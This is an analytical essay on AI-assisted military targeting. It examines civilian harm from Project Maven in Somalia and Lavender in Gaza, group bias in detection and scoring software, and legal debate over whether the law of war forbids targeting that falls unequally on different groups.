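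*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes the software's role, drawing on journalist Katrina Manson's book about Project Maven. Most of the surveillance was trained on the compound, and the human observers missed the vehicle. Maven's software detected it, and the ground commander then called in the attack. The US military rejected Barakat's claim that the attack had harmed civilians. It opened a second review after an investigation by the American broadcaster NPR but never released the results.

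If Barakat's account is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, and the mistake came afterward, when somebody decided that the people inside were a threat. That night would have counted as a success in a test of how well Maven detects vehicles, and a comparison of its detection rates between groups would have shown nothing wrong.

The published accuracy figures for Maven mostly concern this first step. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which the software identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, the software's rate fell below 30 per cent. These figures are a reason for caution, though they are some years old. Even perfect accuracy at this step would not have helped the men in the van. It might have made such attacks more common, because a force that sees every vehicle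 near a raid has more vehicles to judge.

### How often is misidentification the cause?

These four strikes became known because reporters or charities kept asking about them, so they may not be typical. Studies of many strikes are a better guide to how often each kind of error occurs. Crootof cites experts who reviewed more than 2,000 incidents and found that misidentification had caused half of all civilian harm incidents in Afghanistan. She also reports that as special operations missions harmed civilians less often, they succeeded more often.

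The figure of one half is a share of incidents, not deaths, so a strike that killed one misidentified farmer counts as much as the attack on the Kunduz hospital. Misidentification might account for well over or well under half of the deaths, depending on which strikes killed the most people.

The true share of incidents in which civilians were mistaken for fighters could also be higher, because an army that records a dead civilian as a fighter doesn't report the death as civilian harm. The Intercept (2019) found a similar case in Somalia, where the US military had counted a dead person as a terrorist without claiming any link to al-Shabaab, the armed group it was fighting. Officers have less reason to deny that the dead were civilians when a strike on a real target kills people nearby whom the military hadn't noticed.

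Even so, misidentification caused about half of the cases of civilian harm in one of the longest American wars, which is a large share. The statistic has no breakdown by ethnicity, religion or sex.

### Somalia before and after Maven

In December 2017 the US military brought Maven to an airbase in Somalia, where US forces had been carrying out raids and drone strikes for over a decade. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, the Airwars edition of the same article, compared civilian harm in the two years before and after that date. The first three rows of the table, except for the deaths per strike, and the last row come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026).

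| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum number of civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Share of strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. If each strike had still killed 0.39 civilians on average, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, 35 more than before. The other 19 additional deaths came from the rise in deaths per strike. That rise is a better indicator of accuracy than the increase in total deaths, but it is based on small numbers. One in seven of 64 strikes is only about nine, so a gap like the one in the last row could easily arise by chance.

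The comparison also covers all strikes in each period, not just those involving Maven, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes those are. Shabibi acknowledges that other things changed too. In March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia as an "area of active hostilities". Before then, American forces needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules, let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and used private contractors more.

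The strict rules covered most of the earlier period and the looser rules all of the later one. That alone could have raised both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike. An analyst could reduce the problem by starting the comparison in April 2017, after the rules changed, but that would leave only eight months before Maven arrived. The official figures don't help. According to Space Daily's *Civilian deaths mount as US drone strikes in Somalia escalate*, US Africa Command maintained that none of its 110 strikes since June 2017 had killed or injured any civilians, while Amnesty International had documented civilian deaths in several of them.

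The Somalia data therefore do not show that Maven killed more civilians. They are stronger evidence against the claim that AI makes targeting safer for civilians. Palantir, which supplies Maven's main platform, told Airwars and The Intercept that its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. If Maven did improve accuracy in Somalia, the improvement was too small to outweigh the other changes at the time, and nobody has published evidence of it.

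### What the inquiries did not ask

Group bias may matter more than these cases suggest, because official investigators hardly ever ask about it. They ask whether the crew had the right coordinates and followed the rules of engagement, which helps explain why their reports don't mention ethnicity. They also investigate few strikes. A journalist's account republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund cites a 2020 study that found most incidents of civilian casualties after 2001 went uninvestigated.

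A single strike has no error rate to compare, so studying the Minab strike alone could not reveal a disparity between groups. Investigators would need to compare many strikes. Four inquiries don't use the word "bias" in its group sense, but that is almost no evidence that it was absent.

The causes that the inquiries identify are better evidence. The causes given for Minab and Kunduz could have led to the same mistakes with any population. An outdated entry misled planners about an Iranian school in 2026, and old maps had misled them about a Chinese embassy in 1999. The entry would have been just as wrong if the pupils in Minab had been of another religion. This doesn't prove that every official took the same care, but group bias isn't needed to explain why the missiles hit the wrong building.

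The Kabul strike is less clear. Confirmation bias explains how analysts held on to a belief, but not where it came from. In Kabul, it came from specific intelligence about a car. In other strikes, it might come from an assumption about a whole category of people, such as that "military-age males" are fighters, and investigators who stopped at "confirmation bias" would miss that assumption.

The strongest evidence for the objection comes from Somalia. Colin Carroll, who was in charge of integrating Maven into military operations, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars. Manson writes that "the operational risks of messing up weren't as high" there. A military that tries out an immature system where mistakes will hurt it least gives civilians there less protection than civilians elsewhere, even though their nationality wouldn't be an input to any model.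 An auditor who looked only at Maven's error rates within Somalia would miss this too, but one who compared the rules for approving strikes in Somalia with those in Iraq or Afghanistan might notice it.

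## When does bias against a group lead to attacks on civilians?

The mistakes at Minab and Kunduz could have happened to any population. Others fall mainly on particular groups because developers, analysts or commanders made false assumptions about them. If such an assumption puts a civilian on a target list and an officer acts on it, group bias has caused a failure of distinction.

The legal case for linking the two problems depends on the reasonable-belief standard, under which a repeated mistake is harder to excuse than a single one. If an army's software regularly mistakes the men of one community for fighters, and the army knows this or would have found out by checking, its officers can no longer reasonably rely on the software to identify fighters in that community. SIPRI concludes that armies' discretion in choosing what features to look for does not cover an unreasonable criterion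 that leads to "foreseeable and systematic errors", though it reports that some experts consider that discretion broad. Evidence of group bias can therefore make an attack unlawful when it would otherwise have been an excusable mistake.

### Misidentified, or never detected

SIPRI describes two ways bias harms civilians. Software may misidentify them as lawful targets or fail to detect them near a target.

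Misidentification usually begins when a system treats a trait that civilians share as a sign of a target, such as the prepaid phones and hunters' rifles in SIPRI's examples. Bruun and Bo, summarising SIPRI's findings on the ICRC's law and policy blog, point out that migrant workers may use prepaid phones heavily. The software would then mark more migrants, even though nobody programmed it to look for them. SIPRI also includes people whose disability affects how they react. If a system was trained without examples of such people, it may classify a man as hostile because he shouts or does not respond to an order.

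The same thing can happen with buildings. In one of SIPRI's hypothetical cases, a munition searches for temporary command centres, partly by the movement of people around them. If its developers knew little about local religious practice, the munition could treat a prayer gathering as a sign of military activity.

Targeting systems can fail to detect some civilians, such as people in wheelchairs or in districts with few phones. Software built on pre-war data would miss more people as a war went on, because the share of people with disabilities can rise from about 16 per cent in peacetime to as much as 30 per cent during conflict, according to figures cited by SIPRI.

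A case about surrender connects bias to the law most directly. The experts considered a loitering munition (a drone that circles until it finds a target) that would not attack anyone with both arms raised. Several objected that people surrender differently in different cultures, and that recordings of real surrenders are rare. The experts broadly agreed that a weapon unable to recognise local ways of surrendering could not lawfully attack people. This is a serious difficulty for Wood's suggestion that machines can recognise surrender, because a gesture clear to one army may not be clear to another.

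SIPRI drew these examples from existing literature, five interviews and its workshop, where 15 experts discussed invented cases. They explain how bias could get civilians killed, but SIPRI does not estimate how often this happens. In SIPRI's view, an officer breaches the duty to take precautions, rather than the principle of distinction, by acting on a flawed recommendation without considering bias or making further checks. Carelessness can be enough for that breach, so nobody has to prove that the officer meant to harm the group.

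### Cadets, guns and tools

Soldiers' biases predate targeting software. A 2009 study tested 37 male cadets at Norwich University, an American military college. Images of guns or tools appeared briefly on a screen, and the cadets had to decide quickly whether to shoot. When an image of a Middle Eastern man in traditional clothing came first, the cadets reacted to guns faster and more accurately, but they were also more likely to mistake tools for guns.

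François-Blouin's Lieber Institute post cites the study for the cadets' faster and more accurate responses, but the rest of the result matters more to civilians. *Understanding racial bias through electroencephalography*, a review of brain-activity studies, reports the full result, which suggests that the cadets had become readier to see a gun, not better at telling guns from tools. That readiness helps when there is a gun but harms an innocent person when there is not. An army that tested only how quickly its soldiers recognised armed men would have recorded this bias as an improvement.

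Newer research supports part of the finding. *Police officers' prejudice and distrust towards racialized groups* reports a similar test of about 440 police officers and civilians. Participants responded faster and made fewer errors when an armed person was Arab than when he was white, though the differences were fairly small. Fleming and Porter (2021), in *Shooter Bias in a Weapon Identification Task*, found that police officers had lower false-alarm rates overall than cadets, veterans or civilians. Training or experience may therefore help, although the remaining false alarms could still fall more heavily on some groups.

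The study tested only 37 students at one college, and most targeting decisions take longer than a fraction of a second, so it is better evidence about a soldier at a checkpoint than about an analyst with a week of video. It may still matter for software, because people like these cadets label the images used to train models. If annotators are more likely to label an unclear object as a rifle when an Arab man is holding it, a model trained on their labels will learn to make the same mistake.

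Equal error rates would largely fix this problem. Whether someone is holding a gun is a relevant question, and the cadets made more mistakes about it when judging Middle Eastern men. If training lowered that error rate to the rate for everyone else, fewer unarmed people would be at risk and nobody would be worse off. In this case, an auditor looking for group bias and a lawyer concerned with distinction would want the same fix.

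### Military-age males and signature strikes

Such repairs don't work when the criterion itself is wrong. During drone campaigns, some defence and intelligence agencies used the category "military-age male" to describe what a fighter typically looks like. François-Blouin cites research finding that the American threshold for killing someone by drone was lower for men than for women under both George W. Bush and Barack Obama.

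The category "military-age male" also affected how officials counted the dead. In 2012 Jo Becker and Scott Shane reported in The New York Times that the Obama administration counted all military-age males in a strike zone as combatants unless explicit intelligence proved them innocent after their deaths. The White House rejected that description the following year, saying it did not consider all military-age men near a target to be combatants.

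The counting method matters even if it never influenced a decision to fire. If an army records every dead man as a fighter and later trains a model on those records, the model will learn that being a man is strong evidence of being a fighter. Testing the model against the same records would reveal few false positives, because the records label hardly any men as civilians.

In signature strikes, first in Pakistan and later in Yemen, the United States attacked people whose names it did not know because their behaviour matched a pattern, or signature, that it associated with militants. A strike is not unlawful merely because the target is unidentified. Soldiers in ordinary battles rarely know whom they are shooting at, and a man firing a mortar is a lawful target whatever his name. The lawfulness of a signature strike depends on the signature. Firing a mortar is taking a direct part in hostilities,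 but in a region where most men own rifles, civilians also travel in convoys of armed men.

Suppose two ethnic communities each have 1,000 adult men and 1,000 adult women. In each, 100 of the men are fighters and none of the women are. Software that marks every man would put 900 civilians from each community on the target list. Yet in both communities it marks half of the adults, finds all the fighters, wrongly marks 47 per cent of the civilians, and has a precision of 10 per cent. Because the base rates are equal, it satisfies independence, separation and sufficiency, so an auditor who compared the two communities would find the system perfectly fair.

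An audit by sex would reveal the problem, since the software wrongly marks every civilian man and no civilian woman. But equalising those rates is not enough, because an engineer could do it by marking the women too. The remedy is to stop treating sex as evidence of being a fighter and to look at what each man does or which force he belongs to.

Sex carries some information, since nearly all the fighters in many wars are men. This base rate can properly make an officer doubt that a woman marked as a target is a fighter. But it cannot replace checking whether a man is a fighter, since being male does not distinguish him from the civilian men in the district.

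### Who does a person detector miss?

Researchers have measured group differences in software that detects people, mostly for self-driving cars. Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019), in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, labelled pedestrians in a large set of driving images by skin tone. The detectors they tested performed better on pedestrians with lighter skin, and neither the time of day nor objects blocking the view explained the difference.

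In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested eight pedestrian detectors on more than 8,000 images labelled for age, sex and skin tone. Age made the clearest difference, with a miss rate about 20 percentage points higher for children than for adults. Differences between the sexes became significant at night.

Bias against disabled people has been measured less, but Jutta Treviranus, a Canadian specialist in inclusive design, informally tested several models for guiding self-driving cars on footage of a friend who pushes her wheelchair backwards with her feet. All of them would have driven on through the crossing. After training on more examples of people in wheelchairs, the models gave the same result with greater confidence, apparently because most wheelchair users travel in the direction they face. Adding more examples of an underrepresented group to the training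 data doesn't necessarily protect its unusual members.

These results carry over to war unevenly. A car's camera is at street level and close to pedestrians, while a drone's may be several kilometres up, so that a person appears as a handful of pixels. Many military cameras detect heat, so a gap that depends on skin colour in daylight images may shrink or disappear. The gap for children is more likely to persist if it arises from their size, since they are small in thermal images too. Software that works from phone records has different gaps, such as between people who own phones and people who do not. Armed forces publish almost nothing that would allow a comparison.

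If a military detector missed children as often as these pedestrian detectors do, planners would undercount civilians and underestimate the harm of a strike. The remedy is to detect more children, not merely to close the gap with adults. Comparing groups is most useful here for finding out whom the software overlooks. An officer who knows that it misses many children can assume that a house with two adults in view may also contain children, even before anyone improves the model.

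### What officers said about Lavender

Lavender is the best-known case in which these faults may have combined. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by Yuval Abraham with the Hebrew-language site Local Call, relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had first-hand experience with AI targeting in Gaza.

According to these officers, Lavender gave almost every one of Gaza's 2.3 million residents a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be active in the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It learned the features of known operatives and looked for the same features in everyone else. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, gives examples of features for such a system, though it does not name Lavender. They include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing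 address frequently. People fleeing bombardment also change phones and addresses often.

An officer had to set the score at which a person became a target, and that score changed. A senior officer whom the article calls B. described constant pressure for more targets and said that on days without enough of them, "we attacked at a lower threshold". The pressure came from the top. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, cites an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war, where Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why the air force had struck 1,500 targets and not 5,000. The chief of staff answered that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets. By 10 November 2023, the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets.

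The definition of an operative changed too. B. said Lavender marked 37,000 people at its peak, but that the number depended on "where you set the bar of what a Hamas operative is". When the definition was broad, Lavender also marked police officers and civil defence workers. A source who worked with the data science team said the team had included civil defence workers and employees of Hamas's Internal Security Ministry in the training data. This made Lavender more likely to mark other civilians with similar communication patterns.

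About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of Lavender's targets by hand. They judged 90 per cent of them correct, and the army then allowed officers to adopt its lists without examining the underlying intelligence. If the same error rate held for all 37,000 people Lavender marked, 3,700 of them would have been marked wrongly. A Lieber Institute post similarly concludes that Lavender may have misidentified thousands of civilians.

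The real number could be higher or lower. The check measured precision at the cut-off and definition then in use, and precision normally falls when officers lower the cut-off. The checkers were also looking for affiliation with Hamas, which is broader than being a lawful target. Under the ICRC's guidance, a member of the military wing with no combat function is still a civilian, and a civil defence worker is normally a civilian under any view. If the checkers shared the loose definition in the training data, they would have counted some civilians as correct marks. The number could be lower because the army did not necessarily attack everyone Lavender marked.

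The software's false positive rate would have looked very good, since 3,700 wrong marks among the more than two million residents who were not operatives is less than 0.2 per cent. Comparing error rates by ethnicity would have revealed little, because nearly all of these residents were Palestinians.

### "We only checked that the target was a man"

The officers said that before bombing the home of a suspected junior militant, they checked only one thing about the target's identity, whether he was male, usually by listening to a voice. The army assumed that Hamas and Islamic Jihad had no women in their military wings, so a woman on the list was probably a mistake. B. felt he had "zero added value as a human" and spent about 20 seconds on each person.

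That inference is sensible as far as it goes. Checking the target's sex catches the error if an operative has given his phone to his wife, but not if he has given it to his brother or son. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes arose this way, with the phone in the hands of a son, an older brother "or just a random man". The officers were right to use sex as a reason to remove women, but they also treated it as sufficient confirmation for men. No further check protected a civilian man marked in error, and one source said that Lavender also marked some minors.

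Two of the officers defended the method. One argued that war left no time to verify every junior militant, and that only senior commanders were worth an officer's time. This reverses the usual reasoning about doubt. Even Schmitt and Schauss, who let attackers accept more uncertainty when a target is more valuable, would expect more certainty before an attack on a junior militant at home with his family.

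After the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, B. trusted a statistical mechanism more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". A grieving soldier may well be more biased against Palestinians than a scoring program, so human judgement isn't necessarily fairer. But the people who set up and used Lavender weren't calm either. They chose its training examples, its definition of an operative and its cut-off, and by B.'s own account they lowered the cut-off when superiors shouted for more targets.

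Even a perfect classifier would have spared only some of the civilians. One officer gave the example of a house with one operative and ten other people, most of them women and children. If ten such strikes killed everyone in the houses, and nine of the marked men were fighters and one was a civilian, the dead would be nine fighters and 101 civilians. Avoiding the one mistaken strike would save 11 civilians, but the other 90 would still die. Two sources said that the army allowed officers to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior operative. Whether those deaths were lawful depends on proportionality, and identifying targets more accurately would not settle that question.

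### Denial and later evidence

The Israeli military denies most of this account. It told the Guardian that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must independently verify each target and that commanders assess the expected civilian harm of each strike.

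Besides the anonymous officers' accounts, the article cites a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University by the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre. He described a system that ranked people by their likeness to known militants, with a threshold that the unit set, and said the army had used it in Gaza in 2021. If he was describing Lavender or its predecessor, the military's description of it as "simply a database" is hard to accept. He also stressed that people make the final decisions, which fits the military's account. The most legally important dispute is therefore whether, in practice, analysts verified each target or only confirmed that he was a man.

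Nobody outside the Israeli military can yet settle this question for its AI systems in Gaza. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that outsiders cannot fully judge reports about the systems without access to them, but concludes that the military's use of AI has been more about speed than accuracy. The Washington Post interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the systems for a report republished by the NZ Herald. Some thought automation had made it easier to generate large numbers of targets quickly, including low-level militants.

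Later reporting has focused on the total number of civilians killed. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* compares a classified Israeli tally of dead militants with government claims of one or two civilian deaths for each militant. A civilian share of 83 per cent would mean about five civilian deaths for each militant. The army confirmed that the database exists. The figure is strong evidence against the official ratio, but it does not separate people whom Lavender misidentified from people who died beside a real target.

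*'NAZA'* (Abraham and Szor, 2026) describes interviews with 24 Israeli soldiers, most of them intelligence officers, for a documentary of the same name. The filmmakers had already published some of the testimony, and Abraham also wrote the original Lavender article, so the film is not independent confirmation. Its main claim is also different, as the filmmakers argue that the killing of civilians was intentional and that in many cases the supposed target was not even in the house. The Israeli military called the film "distorted, misleading and disingenuous" (quoted in Kampmark, 2026, *The language of extermination*).

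In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with the German site Netzpolitik, Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak discuss an analysis that found Lavender in violation of IHL. If the officers' testimony is accurate, that finding is hard to avoid, and it does not depend on group bias. An officer who spends twenty seconds checking a target's sex has not done everything feasible to verify that he is a fighter, particularly when the man is asleep at home and will probably be there the next night.

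Bias still helps to explain who was on the list. Civil defence workers, police officers and militants' relatives were at higher risk than other civilians because of their jobs and families, and young men were because the one remaining check could not screen them out. An auditor could have found this by comparing error rates by occupation and sex. But to fix it, the army would have had to remove civilians from the category "Hamas operative" and verify the men's status, which is what applying the rule of distinction correctly requires. Equalising the error rates while keeping the loose definition would only have spread the errors to other civilians.

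### Is the line itself drawn with ideas of sex and race?

Some feminist and postcolonial scholars think the account so far concedes too much to the law, because it treats the line between civilian and combatant as neutral and finds bias only in the people or models that misapply it. Helen Kinsella argues in *The Image before the Weapon* (2011) that ideas about gender, innocence and civilisation shaped the line itself. Writers on war long explained the protection of civilians by pointing to women and children, whom they considered weak and harmless. Men outside the army had less secure protection because they did not fit that description.

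Race also shaped whom the laws of war protected. The British *Manual of Military Law* of 1914 stated that the rules of international law applied only to war between "civilized nations" and not to war with "uncivilized States and tribes". A colonial officer who shelled a village was therefore applying the rules as his own government had stated them, under which the villagers had no protection.

Critics see the same ideas in modern practice. When fighters wear no uniform, somebody has to decide what a fighter looks like, and the legal text doesn't specify this. These critics argue that the category "military-age male" is how the rule works wherever status is hard to see, mostly in wars that richer countries fight in poorer ones, and not just a mistake that careless officials added to a neutral rule. In their view, a targeting model makes this image of a fighter permanent by encoding it in its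 weights.

In *"Innocent Women and Children"* (2006), Charli Carpenter argues that soldiers, diplomats and aid workers use sex as a proxy for civilian status, which can leave civilian men unprotected. When the United Nations evacuated people from the besieged Bosnian town of Srebrenica in 1993, it took mainly women, children and the wounded. Two years later, Bosnian Serb forces killed about 8,000 men and boys there. Carpenter argues that the proxy distorts the norm of protecting civilians, and that the remedy is to apply that norm to civilian men as well.

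The legal text supports the reply. Article 50 of Additional Protocol I defines civilians as people who do not belong to the armed forces, without mentioning sex or race, and its presumption of civilian status protects men and women equally when their status is in doubt. The reply also explains why the critics' examples are wrongs, since without a rule that protects every civilian, it would be hard to say what was wrong with counting all the dead men as fighters.

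Critics can answer that a rule armies have applied unequally for a century, however it was worded, does not do what its defenders claim, and that better training data will not change who gets the benefit of the doubt. History supports them on that point. A developer who agrees still has to choose proxies for identifying a fighter without a uniform, and will probably draw them from records made by soldiers who held the old assumptions about who is a fighter. Those records need to be checked against the legal test for each person, and a model's equal accuracy in reproducing them for every group does not replace that check.

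## Does the law of war forbid targeting that falls unequally on different groups?

Attacks that fall unequally on a group are often unlawful for reasons other than the inequality, as when an army kills the men of a district without verifying that they are fighters. It is less clear whether the inequality itself breaks the law, because lawyers disagree about whether the prohibition of adverse distinction, the law of war's rule against discrimination, applies to attacks.

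The prohibition of adverse distinction forbids an army to treat some people worse than others in the same legal position because of their race, religion, sex or a similar trait. Despite the similar name, it is different from the principle of distinction, which requires an army to distinguish lawful targets from civilians. A camp commander who feeds Christian prisoners less than Muslim ones violates the prohibition without attacking anybody.

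### A rule for people in an army's power

All four Geneva Conventions of 1949 share a provision on civil wars, common Article 3. It requires the parties to treat people who take no active part in the fighting humanely, without adverse distinction based on race, colour, religion or faith, sex, birth, wealth or similar criteria. Article 75 of Additional Protocol I contains a similar guarantee for wars between states and adds language, political opinion, and national or social origin to the list. Rule 88 of the ICRC's study of customary law states the prohibition for both kinds of war.

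The treaties do not define adverse distinction. The drafters thought the idea was self-explanatory and too complex and controversial to define, according to *Equality and Non-Discrimination in Armed Conflict* (Dvaladze, 2024), a discussion between the legal scholar George Dvaladze and four other experts about his book of the same name. *Unveiling claims of discrimination based on nationality in the context of occupation* (Dvaladze, 2023) argues that the term means discrimination. The delegates who negotiated the Geneva Conventions used both terms and attached no separate meaning to "adverse distinction". Lawyers can therefore borrow a test from human rights law, where courts and UN committees have decided many discrimination cases.

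Under that test, a difference in treatment is discrimination if the treatment or its effects put someone at a disadvantage compared with others in a relevantly similar situation. The difference must also be based on an identifiable characteristic, such as ethnicity, sex, age or disability, and lack an objective and reasonable justification. It lacks one if it serves no legitimate purpose or is not necessary and proportionate for achieving one.

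Unequal treatment counts as discrimination only between people of the same legal status. Prisoners of war and interned civilians live under different rules, and that difference alone is not discrimination. Some unequal treatment is also justified. A camp may isolate a prisoner with an infectious disease, and the ICRC gives the example of doctors treating the most severely wounded first.

Discrimination does not have to be deliberate. SIPRI contrasts a camp that denies food to some prisoners because of their sexual orientation with one that serves everyone the same meal and ignores religious dietary rules. Human rights lawyers call the second case indirect discrimination, because some prisoners cannot eat the meal.

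All these examples concern people whom a party to the conflict already holds, and the rule is well established for them. Article 75 covers only people in a party's power. The chapter *Fundamental Guarantees* in the ICRC's study, which contains Rule 88, covers only those people and people who are *hors de combat*. A civilian whom a drone is watching is usually neither a prisoner nor living under the attacker's control.

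### Does the rule reach attacks?

Dvaladze argues that the law of war does forbid such targeting. He regards the prohibition as binding in all circumstances, so an army must identify targets, weigh civilian harm and take precautions without discriminating. He denies that an army could plead military necessity, because a difference in treatment that has a good military reason is not discrimination. He applies this to treating all men of military age in an area as targets. In his view, choosing targets by prejudice instead of verified information breaches both the rules on distinction and precautions and the prohibition of adverse distinction.

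The text of the Protocol gives Timmermans (2022) some support. In his master's paper, *Addressing the Non-Homogenous Nature of the Civilian Population*, he cites the preamble, which requires parties to apply the Protocol fully to everyone it protects. The same sentence forbids adverse distinction, but only on grounds such as the origin of the conflict or the causes for which the parties are fighting, and it does not mention race or sex. It prevents an army from denying protection to people on the side it blames for the war.

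Article 49 of the Protocol is a better basis for the argument. It describes the rules on attacks as additional to the protections in Part II of the Fourth Geneva Convention, which covers whole populations "without any adverse distinction" on grounds such as race, nationality, religion or political opinion. Part II also bans attacks on civilian hospitals, so the rule against discrimination has always protected some people who are not in an army's hands. An army that bombed one religious community's hospitals and spared another's would be applying Part II in a discriminatory way. This does not establish that the rule against discrimination extends to the later rules on distinction and proportionality, since "additional" may mean only that the old protections remain in force.

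Opponents can reply that the states that wrote the Protocol put the prohibition on adverse distinction into several articles but left it out of the rules on attacks. Timmermans concedes this, and also that Rule 88 appears in a chapter about people in a party's power. But the ICRC found no indication that adverse distinction would be lawful under some rules, and no state claims that it is. This silence doesn't help either side much, because an army that chose its targets by religion would be unlikely to defend the practice in public.

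Few states have taken a position. Canada's 1999 military manual treats non-discrimination as an operational principle and requires Canadian forces to apply the law of armed conflict without adverse distinction. France's 2001 manual also recognises the rule. These general statements don't make clear how the rule would apply to an officer choosing a target. In 2006 and 2007 the UN General Assembly called on Myanmar to stop military operations that targeted civilians in ethnic areas, but attacks on civilians are unlawful whatever their ethnicity. SIPRI reports that some states and experts apply the prohibition on adverse distinction to targeting, but it concludes that the question is open and recommends that states publish their own interpretations.

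### Civilians whom the software does not count

A hypothetical case shows what would change if the rule did apply. Planners want to strike two equally important command posts, one in a district where the country's majority lives and one in a district of a linguistic minority. Either strike would kill 20 civilians. The planners use software that estimates civilian numbers from phone activity. It detects 18 of the 20 in the majority district but only 5 of the 20 in the minority district, where few people own phones. The commander judges that each post would justify up to 10 civilian deaths, so she cancels the strike in the majority district and approves the other, which kills 20 civilians.

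She has not breached the principle of distinction, because she aimed at a lawful target. Proportionality depends on what she could reasonably have expected. If she had no way of knowing about the undercount, she expected five deaths, which was within her limit. If she knew that the software found only one person in four there, she should have multiplied its count by four and cancelled this strike too.

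The duty to take precautions applies earlier. In SIPRI's view, leaving certain groups out of the data would show a failure to take the care the law requires. The existing rules therefore forbid most of what went wrong here. No comparison between the districts is needed, since the minority's complaint would be just as strong if the software had undercounted everyone.

Under the four conditions, the commander's decisions also look discriminatory. The minority faced a greater risk of death than people in the same position in the other district. The software never used language as an input, but indirect discrimination covers the software's effect on a linguistic group. Common Article 3 prohibits adverse distinction based on wealth, so the case might succeed even if the difference in phone ownership reflected only poverty.

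Whether the unequal effect counts as discrimination then depends on the justification for using the data. On the first day of a war, phone data may be the best information available, and using it serves a legitimate purpose. That justification disappears once the planners know about the gap, because correcting the count takes almost no effort. But planners who leave it uncorrected have also failed to take feasible precautions, so the discrimination rule describes the wrong more fully without forbidding anything new.

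A ban on discrimination would add more if each strike were defensible on its own. Suppose the army has enough drones to check the surroundings of half its targets, and it sends them all to majority districts. After any strike in a minority district, it can say that no drone was available and that further checks were not feasible. The ban would require it to explain why it sent every drone to majority districts. The army might have a good reason, such as the larger number of people living there. Dvaladze rules out administrative inconvenience, tradition and prevailing stereotypes as legitimate reasons, according to Vanessa Murphy, an ICRC legal adviser who took part in the discussion of his book.

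Arguably, the precautions rule already covers this case. SIPRI reads it as requiring armies to consider differences of sex, age, ethnicity and disability so that every group receives equal protection. A separate rule on discrimination would add little if states accepted that broad reading, but the precautions rule would not cover the allocation of drones if states applied it only to each attack separately.

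If planners deliberately counted only women and children as civilians near a target, they would breach proportionality, because the rule protects civilian men too. Timmermans, following Dvaladze, also treats excluding a whole category of civilians as adverse distinction. Whether planners may give some civilians extra weight is less clear. The law professor Yoram Dinstein argues that people intuitively regard the deaths of children in a kindergarten as worse than those of men in a bar. A commander may be stricter than the law requires in order to spare children, but may not treat the men's deaths as if they hardly counted.

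### The problem of proof

The two command posts in my invented case were easy to compare because they had the same value and the same number of neighbours. Real attacks differ in their targets, weapons, timing and urgency, as Alexander Breitegger, a senior legal adviser at the ICRC, pointed out in the discussion. To show that an army had applied proportionality in a discriminatory way, an investigator would have to compare similar attacks in similar situations. The investigator would also need to know the military advantage the commander expected from each attack, and armies rarely release that information. Dvaladze himself accepts that a finding of discrimination would be difficult, if not impossible.

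The objection is weaker when the difference comes from software. Testers can run the same program on recordings of two districts where they know how many people were present, and compare the counts without knowing anything about military advantage. Nelly Kamunde, a Kenyan lawyer in the same discussion, sees auditability as one advantage of algorithms over people. But such a test would show only that the counts were unequal. An investigator would still have to find out whether planners relied on them or corrected them.

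Breitegger accepts that differences between civilians can matter in an attack. Soldiers may mistake a blind man unfolding a white cane for someone drawing a weapon. A radio warning does not reach deaf people, and an hour's warning may be too short for families with a disabled relative. Kamunde would call it discrimination to give everyone the same warning when some are too old to run, though she makes allowance for attackers who cannot do better. The duty to take feasible precautions covers both concerns, so armies could act on them before anyone settles the scope of adverse distinction.

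Kamunde also proposes treating discrimination as a "second-layer" violation, added to the breach of an ordinary rule on attacks. She takes an example from Dvaladze's book. In 1984 Soviet aircraft bombed farmland in parts of Afghanistan where resistance was strong, to punish the people living there. Kamunde would bring one charge for attacking civilian property and another for singling out certain civilians.

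But the bombing was already unlawful, so the additional charge would not protect any farmer whom the existing rule failed to protect. In the 1980s, the American legal scholar Peter Westen made the same criticism of equality in general, calling equality an "empty idea". He argued that once we know what each person is owed, saying that they are owed it equally adds nothing.

Murphy replies that rules on equality prohibit some conduct that the specific rules do not. The drones sent only to majority districts may be an example. She also reports Dvaladze's view that such gaps are uncommon, because the law of war already covers most serious harms in detail. One of his own reasons for naming discrimination, given in his 2023 article, is that the charge draws attention to a pattern of violations against a group, which separate complaints can miss. He warns that lawyers will weaken the idea of discrimination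 if they use it where the four conditions are not met, and that states often resist such claims.

A ban on discriminatory attacks might also apply to lawful targets, which would be a larger change. Suppose an army attacks enemy soldiers of one religion and spares those of another, for no military reason. It harms no civilians and complies fully with the rule of distinction, but all four conditions for discrimination appear to be met. Scholars who want to extend the rule against discrimination write almost entirely about civilians, and would need to say whether soldiers who are fighting could also rely on it.

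### Freedom from bias as a separate standard

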